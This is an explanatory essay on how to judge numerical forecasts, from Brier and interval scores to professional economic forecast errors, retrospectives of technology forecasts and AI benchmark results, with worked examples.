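# How reliable are numerical forecasts of AI capability and its economic effects?

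## What makes a numerical forecast accurate

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often come as exact numbers. A research group predicts the score that the best AI model will reach on a test by next December. A survey of researchers produces a year in which machines will outperform people at some task, and economists put percentages on the jobs AI will replace or the growth it will add. A date, a range and a probability can each be wrong in a different way, so checking a forecast takes more than comparing it with the outcome. Most of the methods for doing this come from weather forecasting, statistics and psychology.

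Many AI forecasts concern benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks, so their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that on 29 of them, the top models' scores were too close to tell the models apart reliably.

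### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast is a single best guess, usually the median, which the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A range forecast is an interval with a stated chance of containing the outcome. An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 10% chance that it falls above. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) points out that ranges convey uncertainty that point forecasts leave out. For example, two people may both name 2030 as the median year for a milestone, but one may give a range of 2029 to 2031 while the other, who is much less certain, gives 2027 to 2060.

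A forecast of whether an event will happen is usually best given as a probability. It can also be conditional on a scenario, such as a 60% chance of the event if spending on AI chips keeps doubling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a careful forecaster in September 2024 would have handled questions about American policy in 2025, by estimating each answer under a Republican and under a Democratic win and then averaging over the two outcomes. In the chip example, if there is a 70% chance that spending keeps doubling and a 20% chance of the event if it does not, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so scenarios with many conditions are hard to score.

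### Measuring the error

The simplest measure of a point forecast's accuracy is absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% on a benchmark has an absolute error of 8 points if the best model reaches 62%.

Absolute error is misleading for quantities that grow exponentially, such as computing power. If the outcome is 400 units, forecasts of 100 and 1,600 are both wrong by a factor of four, but their absolute errors are 300 and 1,200. Stating the error as a multiple treats the two forecasts alike and allows it to be converted into time. If the quantity doubles every six months, a factor of four is two doublings, so the forecast was off by a year. Absolute error can also be misleading for benchmark scores near their maximum. If the forecast is 97% and the outcome is 99%, the error is only 2 points, but the forecaster expected three times as many failed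 tasks as there were.

The basic check on ranges is coverage, the share that contain the outcome. Ranges are calibrated if coverage matches the stated chance, so that 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time. Most people, including professional economists, give ranges that are too narrow, a habit Moore and Healy call overprecision. They report that in typical experiments 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

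Forecast ranges can have good average coverage and still be faulty, since ranges that are too wide in calm periods may offset ranges that are too narrow in turbulent ones. Coverage also doesn't reward precision. A range of 0 to 100% for a test score always contains the outcome but is uninformative. Allen and colleagues therefore use the interval score, where lower is better. It equals the width of the range plus, when the outcome falls outside, a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the range missed. Here α is the chance left outside the range, 0.2 for an 80% range, so the multiplier is 10. If the outcome is 85, an 80% range of 60 to 80 scores 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, and one of 50 to 90 scores 40. If the outcome is 75, the narrower range scores 20 and the wider one still scores 40.

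### The Brier score and the baseline

For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the Brier score. Let p be the stated probability and y the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is

(p − y)²

and a forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is complete confidence in the wrong answer, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

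Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to announce a probability they didn't believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but announces p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. The second term is uncertainty that they cannot remove by changing the forecast they announce.

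A raw Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. If events of a certain kind happen 5% of the time, someone who forecasts 5% every time can expect a score of 0.0475. Someone who forecasts 50% on even-odds questions scores 0.25. Forecasters who choose their own questions can therefore look good by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) addresses this problem by comparing people's scores within each question.

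The general remedy is to compare forecasters with a baseline they should beat, a mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". *Forecasting* (2020) defines the skill score as the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the baseline's. In Brier's own example, rain fell on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time, so the skill score was about 55%. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice what the formula above would give, but the skill score is the same.) Nobody could have known the 30% in advance, but a constant 20%, standing in for a long-run climate average, would have scored 0.44.

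The choice of baseline matters a great deal for AI forecasts. If a quantity has doubled every year for a decade, a forecaster needs no insight to beat a baseline of "no change", so a better test is whether the forecast is more accurate than extrapolating the past trend.

Probabilities, like ranges, can be calibrated. When a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is necessary for trusting a forecaster but far from sufficient. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

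### Ten ranges, five hits

Suppose a forecaster publishes ten 80% ranges and only five contain the outcome, when about eight should. If the ranges were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of exactly k hits would be C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. Adding this up for k = 0 to 5 gives about a 3% chance of five or fewer hits. If the ranges really held the outcome only half the time, that chance would be 62%. On these assumptions, the record is fairly strong evidence of overprecision.

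If all ten questions are about AI in the same year, every answer depends on the pace of AI progress. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a year much like the one the forecaster expected, in which each range has a 90% chance of containing the answer, and a 20% chance of a far faster year, in which each has only a 40% chance. Each range still has an 80% chance overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), so the forecaster is as well calibrated as before. But the chance that five or fewer ranges contain the answer is now about 17%, nearly all of it from the faster year, so this result is no longer strong evidence of poor calibration.

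Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for this effect. Let σ² be the variance of a single result (hit or miss) and ρ the correlation between any two results in the same period. With N questions in each of T independent periods, the variance of the measured hit rate is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

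Adding questions shrinks only the first term. In the invented example, ρ is 0.25, and the ten questions carry about as much information as three independent ones. Adding hundreds more about the same year could not raise that number above four. Another year of forecasts would help more, though perhaps less than the formula implies, because a surprisingly fast year for AI may well be followed by another.

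Questions whose outcomes share a cause also distort rankings of forecasters. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) observes that two nearly identical questions count one event twice in a forecaster's total. Paleka and colleagues describe a model in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a long run of later flips will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The calibrated forecast for each flip is 50%. If one rival always says two-thirds and another always says one-third, the one who matches the hidden coin is likely to win, with the calibrated forecaster second. Similarly, the winner of a single contest on AI progress may be the entrant who bet most heavily on the pace that happened to follow.

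### A single miss

Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, so one surprise cannot refute a 70% forecast. It can still count against the forecaster, and it counts more the more confident the forecast was. One analyst, who later wrote for the Center for Politics, gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. When Donald Trump won, that forecast received a Brier score of 0.96, worse than the 0.49 a 70% forecast would have received. Trump's chance of winning was 30% under the 70% forecast, fifteen times the 2% under the 98% forecast.

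Researchers disagree about how many outcomes it takes to tell a good forecaster from a poor one. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that someone who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit tossing a coin. Berry (2024) replies in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that other statistical methods can assess such forecasts in reasonable time, and that forecasts which have survived many election cycles are probably informative. AI forecasts with short lead times (the time from forecast to outcome) can build up a record faster than election forecasts, but a forecast of the year in which AI will match human workers can be checked against only one outcome, perhaps decades later.

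### Settling the question

A forecast question is resolved by a rule fixed in advance, and the choice of rule can change the result. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for one AI model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which carried forward only the notes the model saved. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning between steps. A question asking whether any model would pass 90% by that date would resolve "no" if only the standard harness counted and "yes" if the other harness was allowed. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an older model.

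Published figures can also change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that five metrics changed after the launch, so a careful question names the test setup, the source of the score and the date to read it. Even a careful question can be resolved incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues note repeated mistaken or controversial resolutions on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events.

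### Striking predictions and full records

Forecasters' public reputations seldom rest on their full records. People remember that an economist predicted the crash and forget that the same economist also predicted crashes in years that had none. If one crash occurs in twenty years, and one forecaster put the chance at 90% every year while another put it at 5%, only the first can claim to have seen the crash coming. But the second has the better Brier score, 0.05 compared with 0.77.

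In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Their evidence comes from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of professional forecasters. People who weigh all the evidence rarely predict extreme events, because such events are rare, while people who overreact to a single signal predict them often and are occasionally right. Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, cites Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters in the *Journal*'s data to foresee high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer in California. Forecasters can also be judged unfairly when people remember only one absurd miss.

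Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem by scoring every answer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes one that began in 2011 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, and the organisers put the top 2% of the first year into elite teams. A superforecaster is a person chosen in this way, for a top record in earlier tournaments. If luck alone had produced the first year's ranking, the group's accuracy should have fallen towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the group stayed highly accurate two years running, across hundreds of questions. Those questions were about geopolitics, and skill there does not guarantee skill in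 forecasting AI.

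## Professional forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment

Economists have published numerical forecasts of the American economy for more than half a century. Few forecasters are better placed to learn from their mistakes, because economists have good official data, predict the same quantities repeatedly, and usually learn the outcome within a year or two.

### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

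The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) began in 1968 and is the oldest quarterly survey of economic forecasts in the United States. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. About 40 professional forecasters respond each quarter, according to Adam, Kuang and Xie's *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (2025). The bank prints the latest official figures on the form beside the spaces for answers, so respondents almost certainly see them.

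Respondents give point forecasts for the current quarter and the next four. For a few quantities, including growth and inflation, they also divide 100% probability among ranges such as below 0%, 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, reports in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) that in May 2024 respondents on average gave a 40% chance that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

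Campbell and Moore (2024) used the bins to test for overprecision. According to The Irish Times, they examined 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 and found that the forecasters were 53% confident but correct only 23% of the time. They appear to have measured confidence as the probability each respondent put on the bin they thought most likely, and to have counted a forecast as correct if the outcome fell in that bin.

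On that definition a low hit rate is not a fault in itself. If the bank halved the width of the bins, even an ideal forecaster would hit the favoured bin less often, but would also put less probability on it. The fault is in the gap between 53% and 23%, and the size of such a gap depends partly on the bins. Suppose a forecaster expects errors with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 percentage point, but the real errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the favoured bin, the results are:

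| Width of bin | Confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 20% | 10% |
| 1 point | 38% | 20% |
| 2 points | 68% | 38% |

The forecaster is equally overprecise in every row, but the gap grows from 10 points to 30. On the same assumptions, Campbell and Moore's figures would mean that real errors were about two and a half times as large as the forecasters expected, regardless of bin width.

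They also found that when forecasters were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. This result does not depend on the width of the bins, because someone who is certain should be right every time. A summary in *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal* (2024) mentions little evidence of optimistic bias.

The count of 16,559 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because dozens of respondents forecast the same few outcomes each year.

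### Confidence by lead time

Del Negro and two co-authors used all the bins, not just the most likely one, to estimate a probability distribution for each respondent in each survey from 1982 to 2022. They then divided the squared error of each forecast by the variance of that distribution. This ratio averages one if forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly.

At lead times of one to two years, the ratio of forecasters' actual squared errors to the squared errors they expected averaged between two and four, for both growth and inflation. Their errors were therefore roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as they expected. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range from such a forecaster would contain the outcome only 48% to 64% of the time. At lead times under a year, the ratio was below one, so forecasters were slightly more accurate than they thought.

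The evidence of overconfidence is stronger for growth than for inflation. The ratio for growth was clearly above one only at lead times of more than six quarters, while the margin of error for inflation included one at every lead time. The pattern held when the researchers excluded the pandemic, although the degree of overconfidence changed.

Respondents also differed greatly in how sure they were. Forecasts of next year's growth usually implied a standard deviation below 1 percentage point among the most confident respondents, and often more than 2 among the least confident. Average uncertainty about growth doubled when the pandemic began in 2020. Average uncertainty about inflation did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though most respondents sharply raised their inflation forecasts.

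Campbell and Moore's figures suggest a larger problem than Del Negro's. Their data include the 1970s, and they report a single average, which can hide differences between lead times. Del Negro also notes that a more conventional way of turning bins into a distribution gives quite different results, especially at long lead times. Both studies give reason to distrust the ranges economists give for the year after next, but Del Negro's results don't support widening the ranges for the next few months.

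### How large the errors are

Official bodies usually report past accuracy as a root mean square error. They square each error, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large errors extra weight. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one root mean square error of the forecast.

The best figures for the shortest lead times come from the SPF. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, measured the survey's accuracy from 1985 to 2007. Forecasts of growth in the quarter already under way, made a little under three months before the first official estimate, had a root mean square error of 1.4 percentage points. The error was about 1.8 points for growth four quarters later.

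The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives forecast errors for whole years, based on private and government forecasts released in the summers of 2006 through 2025. There is about a 70% chance that the outcome will be no further from the forecast than these errors.

| Percentage points | Year under way | Next year | Year after next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | ±2.2 |
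| Unemployment rate | ±0.9 | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | ±1.0 | ±1.6 | ±1.4 |

A reader can apply the table to any current forecast. In June 2026 the median forecast among the Federal Reserve's policymakers was 2.3% growth for 2027, according to The FRED Blog. Adding and subtracting 1.8 percentage points gives a 70% range of 0.5% to 4.1%. Multiplying that margin by about 1.25 to 1.3 widens it to an 80% range of roughly 0% to 4.6%, from stagnation to a boom. With errors this large, it would be very hard to check a forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to growth in a given year.

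Agreement among experts is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), policymakers' forecasts of growth in 2026 ranged from 1.5% to 1.8%, excluding the three highest and three lowest. That range was 0.3 percentage points wide, compared with 3.6 for the band based on past forecast errors.

Errors are smaller for averages over several years, because good and bad years partly cancel. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, checked its own record since 1976. CBO (2023) reports a root mean square error of 1.3 percentage points for average growth over two years and 1.1 points over five years, despite the longer lead time. The two-year errors were 1.0 point for unemployment and 1.1 points for inflation. The Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts, had the same errors on all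 three two-year measures.

### Recessions

Growth forecasts have their largest errors in recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani's *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. In April of the year before each recession, the private-sector consensus predicted only 5 of 153. Forecasters tended to expect a weaker year than usual but badly underestimated how weak until the year was almost over, and official forecasters did no better than private ones.

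The American record is similar. BNP Paribas compared next-quarter forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) with outcomes and found that the forecasts were often much too high in recessions. The errors shrank as the lead time shortened, so respondents were learning as the recession went on.

Even a good point forecast would miss most recessions, so predicting only five out of 153 does not by itself show that forecasters did badly. Suppose a forecaster correctly sees a 20% chance of a recession next year. Growth is still the median outcome, so the best single number shows growth, and it will look wrong in the one case out of five when a recession comes. A fairer test is whether the stated probability of recession rises before recessions and stays low at other times. The Federal Reserve's projections can obscure such risks more than CBO's, because Fed policymakers give the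 single most likely outcome, while CBO aims for the middle of the possible outcomes. The slow revisions that An and colleagues found are harder to defend, since bad news is already arriving by the middle of a recession year.

Economists have also predicted a recession that did not happen. In October 2022, those in a *Wall Street Journal* survey put the chance of a US recession within twelve months at 63% on average, but the economy grew by more than 2% in 2023. The forecast's Brier score was 0.40. A single miss is weak evidence about calibration, but it shows that economists do not always err by failing to predict recessions.

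### Shocks and changing data

CBO traces its largest errors to events that every forecaster missed, including turning points in the business cycle, swings in oil prices, the pandemic and changes in the trend of labour productivity. Many economists expect AI to change that trend. Because forecasters miss the same events, one who is as accurate as the others may still make large errors.

Some of these errors persisted for decades, even though forecasters could see how their earlier forecasts had turned out. Interest rates drifted down for much of the period, and forecasters kept overestimating them. CBO's five-year forecasts of the rate on three-month government debt were 1.2 percentage points too high on average, and the Blue Chip consensus was 1.3 points too high.

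The inflation forecasts for 2026 show how a shock can make a consensus outdated. In June 2025, the median Federal Reserve policymaker expected 2.4% inflation in 2026, and the highest individual forecast was 3.1%. Energy prices then surged in March 2026 after a conflict began in the Middle East, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026). A table from Yardeni Research shows that the median forecast had risen to 3.6% by June 2026, from 2.7% three months earlier. The forecast covers prices up to the fourth quarter of 2026, so the outcome is not yet known. If inflation is 3.6%, it will be above every policymaker's June 2025 forecast but within the range of about 0.7% to 4.1% implied by past forecast errors.

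Statistical agencies sometimes revise official figures after a forecast has been made, which changes the forecast's measured error. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced a preliminary revision that lowered its job count for March of that year by 911,000 (CBO, 2025). Growth figures are revised too. Stark found that the SPF's error for growth in the current quarter was 1.40 points against the first official figure, 1.68 against the figure published a quarter later and 1.87 against the one published nine quarters later, a total increase of a third. For inflation, the error stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 points whichever official figure was used.

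### Over- and underreaction to news

If forecasters use information well, their errors should not be predictable from their latest revisions. Economists test this by comparing each revision with the revised forecast's error. Forecasters revised too little if outcomes tend to land further in the direction of the revision, and too much if outcomes tend to land back toward the earlier forecast.

Broer and Kohlhas tested inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* and found that the average forecast moves too little, while individual forecasters revise theirs too much.

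The two findings are compatible because forecasters hold different information. Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation and the truth will be 3%. Each forecaster has a private clue that is right on average but can be off by about a percentage point. If they all sensibly move halfway towards their own clues, the average forecast rises only to 2.5%. If they trust their clues too much and move 70% of the way, the average reaches 2.7%, which is still too low. But a forecaster whose clue pointed to 4% then predicts 3.4%, which is too high.

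Adam and colleagues tested this account on 14 economic variables. They compared the official figures printed on the form with each respondent's earlier predictions of those figures to measure how much the news surprised that person. They found that respondents stayed too close to their earlier forecasts for every variable and lead time. In most cases, respondents also gave too little weight to the official news and too much to whatever else had changed their forecasts. A model reproduces these results if forecasters underestimate the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five.

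A rival explanation is that forecasters shade their answers, either towards the consensus because being wrong is less risky when others are wrong too, or away from it to stand out. The SPF weakens both motives by publishing answers without names. Broer and Kohlhas also compared several models of strategic behaviour with the data. Those models implied that forecasters would use public information properly or overreact to all news. The respondents overreacted to some public information and underreacted to the rest, which fits overconfidence better. Adam and colleagues are more open to a strategic explanation, since a wish to stand out could also lead forecasters to rely on private information.

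Their results also help explain why averages of many forecasts do well. When they replaced each respondent's private information with the group's average, errors fell because much of the noise cancelled out.

### Do the forecasts beat a baseline?

The usual defence of professional forecasters is that they beat simple rules at short lead times. Stark tested the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) against a "no change" forecast and against autoregressions, formulas that predict a quantity from its own recent values. He gave the formulas only the data available when the respondents answered, so the formulas could not benefit from later revisions.

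For growth, the SPF's errors were 20% to 30% smaller than those of a "no change" forecast at every lead time. That forecast is easy to beat, because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that the last figure is a poor guide to the next. The autoregressions were harder to beat. For the current quarter, the SPF's errors were nearly 20% smaller than theirs when measured against the first official figures, but the advantage was considerably smaller against revised figures. From the next quarter onwards, the SPF and the autoregressions were about equally accurate.

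The SPF did better on unemployment, with errors about 25% to 40% smaller than those of the same baselines. Much of this advantage came from fresher data, because respondents had already seen the unemployment figure for the first month of the quarter. The gap narrowed considerably when Stark gave a formula the monthly figures too. For inflation, the SPF was clearly more accurate at short lead times, but a year ahead it had lost most of its advantage over a forecast of "no change". For the interest rate on ten-year government bonds, a "no change" forecast was as accurate as the economists' forecasts at the longest lead times.

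So the defence holds for forecasts a few months ahead, although some of the apparent foresight comes from using new data promptly. It is much weaker for forecasts a year ahead, particularly of growth. Stark's sample ends in 2007, just before the financial crisis, so it cannot show whether economists or formulas forecast better in a severe recession. Clark and Mertens, quoted in Croushore (2024), later called professional surveys "competitive (albeit not fully optimal) predictors of future outcomes."

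## Forecasts of technology dates and costs

Unlike economists, people who forecast technology usually predict one-time events, often a decade or more ahead, and few check later whether they were right. To build a track record, researchers have collected old predictions and compared them with what happened.

### Scoring old predictions

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast, such as its method and lead time, were related to its accuracy. They counted a forecast as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast that an event would happen in 2000 was a hit if it happened between 1997 and 2003.

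Only method and lead time made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38% to 39% of Fye's forecasts with lead times of up to ten years were hits, compared with 14% of longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the scoring rule allowed them larger errors. A forecast made 30 years ahead could be off by nine years and still count as a hit, but one made two years ahead could be off by only about seven months.

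Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate, but the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods at predicting when.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, led a larger study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. Again, forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess, but the team could not build a model that predicted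 which forecasts would succeed.

A later study found no such effect of lead time. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and covered population, the economy and other subjects as well as technology. Of the 435 forecasts the team could verify, 152 (35%) were hits. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. It may have held steady partly because the window for a hit widens with lead time.

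The methods differed more:

| Method | Forecasts verified | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

This ranking of methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single report, published in 1964. Hit rates varied more among the three documents that used numerical trends (68%, 43% and 20%) than they did between methods. The methods also covered different subjects, some harder to forecast than others. In economics, 18% of forecasts were hits, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population.

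Fye and Mullins both found that forecasters' dates were as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasters may still be too optimistic about technology in general, because Mullins could measure an error in years only for events that had happened, which excludes predictions of things that still don't exist.

### A much higher score

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a far more favourable result. They collected 81 predictions about the technology of ground warfare in 2020, made by five authors, including a novelist, mostly in the 1990s. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

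Most of the gap between this figure and Fye's 14% probably comes from different definitions of a hit. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if, by 2020, a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use even experimentally, anywhere in the world. If a weapon predicted in 1995 for 2020 appeared in 2005, it would be a hit for Kott and Perconti but a miss under the 30% rule, which allows only mid-2012 to mid-2027. If it appeared in 2024, it would be a miss for Kott and Perconti and a hit under the 30% rule. A planner who wants to know what an enemy might have by 2020 can reasonably prefer Kott and Perconti's test, but it is a poor measure of how well anyone can predict a date.

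They also removed the qualifications from some predictions. When an author had written that a technology might be possible if research went well, they scored this as a prediction that it would exist. They did not count technologies that appeared but that no one had predicted, which they call perhaps a far more serious limitation.

They found that predictions about sensing, communications and computing scored an average of 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar difference among 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 list. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct. Albright attributed this to computing's steady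 trends of rising capability and falling cost, which already existed in 1967 and which the forecasters could extend.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and was left doubting that such archives can teach much. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or for billions.

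Precise forecasts are easier to judge, but the result still depends on the scoring rule. In 1972, carbon dioxide in the air was forecast to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was therefore too high if scored on the level in 2000. But its date was only about five years off, which counts as a hit under the 30% rule because the rule allows an error of more than eight years for a lead time of 28 years.

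Mullins set aside only eight of 769 forecasts as impossible to assess. This seems to contradict Muehlhauser, but Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents partly for their rigour, and 41% of the verified forecasts still needed moderate or heavy interpretation. Mullins's team could not verify 43% of the assessable forecasts because it lacked time or good information.

Even a clear forecast is of limited use without a probability. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters rarely gave one, so we can't tell whether they were well calibrated. There is usually no fair baseline either, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used as one. It is therefore hard to judge skill from a hit rate of 35% or 76%.

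Hit rates also depend on whose predictions researchers choose. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) wanted to avoid people who were famous only for having been right, so he commissioned a review of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded that their record seemed acceptable. Luu, who scored a different group of well-known futurists, was much harsher and put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%.

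### Self-driving cars

Carmakers' promises about self-driving cars illustrate Fye's distinction between whether something happens and when. In August 2016 Ford said it intended to put a high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals into a taxi or ride-sharing service in 2021. It never launched one, and Argo AI, which was developing the technology for it, closed in October 2022. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Ford's date was therefore a good forecast that some company would run driverless taxis by about 2021.

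Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first service in June 2025, about five years late, with a small number of cars in part of Austin, Texas, and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

By the end of 2025, Waymo was running a commercial driverless taxi service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but many people had expected to own cars by then that could drive anywhere without supervision. New Space Economy recommends separate forecasts for technical feasibility, a working prototype, use in operation, commercial adoption and large economic effects. Self-driving cars reached the first few stages years before the last, so a single date for "self-driving cars" could be roughly right or badly wrong depending on the stage. Companies also have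 a reason to name early dates, because these attract investors and customers.

### Costs as a random walk

Prices avoid several of these problems. They are numbers, and for many technologies there is a figure for every year, so a forecaster can extend the trend and check how far similar extensions have missed in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this by generalising Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In their version the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, with random shocks along the way:

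y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ, the drift, is its average yearly change. The shock n(t) averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If an unexpected glut makes a product 20% cheaper one year, the model predicts that it will stay 20% cheaper than it would have been, with further declines starting from the new level. The more common method, fitting a straight line, predicts that the cost will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

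To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average of the last m yearly changes as the drift and extend it from the latest cost. The error has two sources. Each of the τ years to come brings a new shock with variance K², which adds up to K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m noisy changes, so the estimate itself has a variance of K²/m. This mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes K²τ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is the sum of the two:

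K²(τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond estimate that K is about 0.15 for solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity. With ten yearly changes and a lead time of ten years, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 10) = 0.45. The standard deviation is the square root, about 0.67. Because these are logarithms, that corresponds to a factor of about two, so roughly two-thirds of outcomes should fall between half and twice the forecast cost. The same calculation for other lead times gives:

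| Lead time | Two-thirds of outcomes within a factor of | 80% of outcomes within a factor of | Share of variance from misjudging the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9% |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 20 years | 3.2 | 4.4 | 67% |

More data would reduce only the part of the forecast error that comes from misjudging the drift. Even with an unlimited record, two-thirds of outcomes would fall within a factor of 1.6 of the ten-year forecast. New technologies often have short records, and the same difficulty affects forecasts of other exponential trends, such as growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

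If the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 a year, about the rate for solar modules since 1980, a standard deviation of 0.67 equals nearly seven years of progress. A ten-year-ahead forecast of when a technology will reach a certain price can easily miss by that much, even if the forecaster's reasoning is sound.

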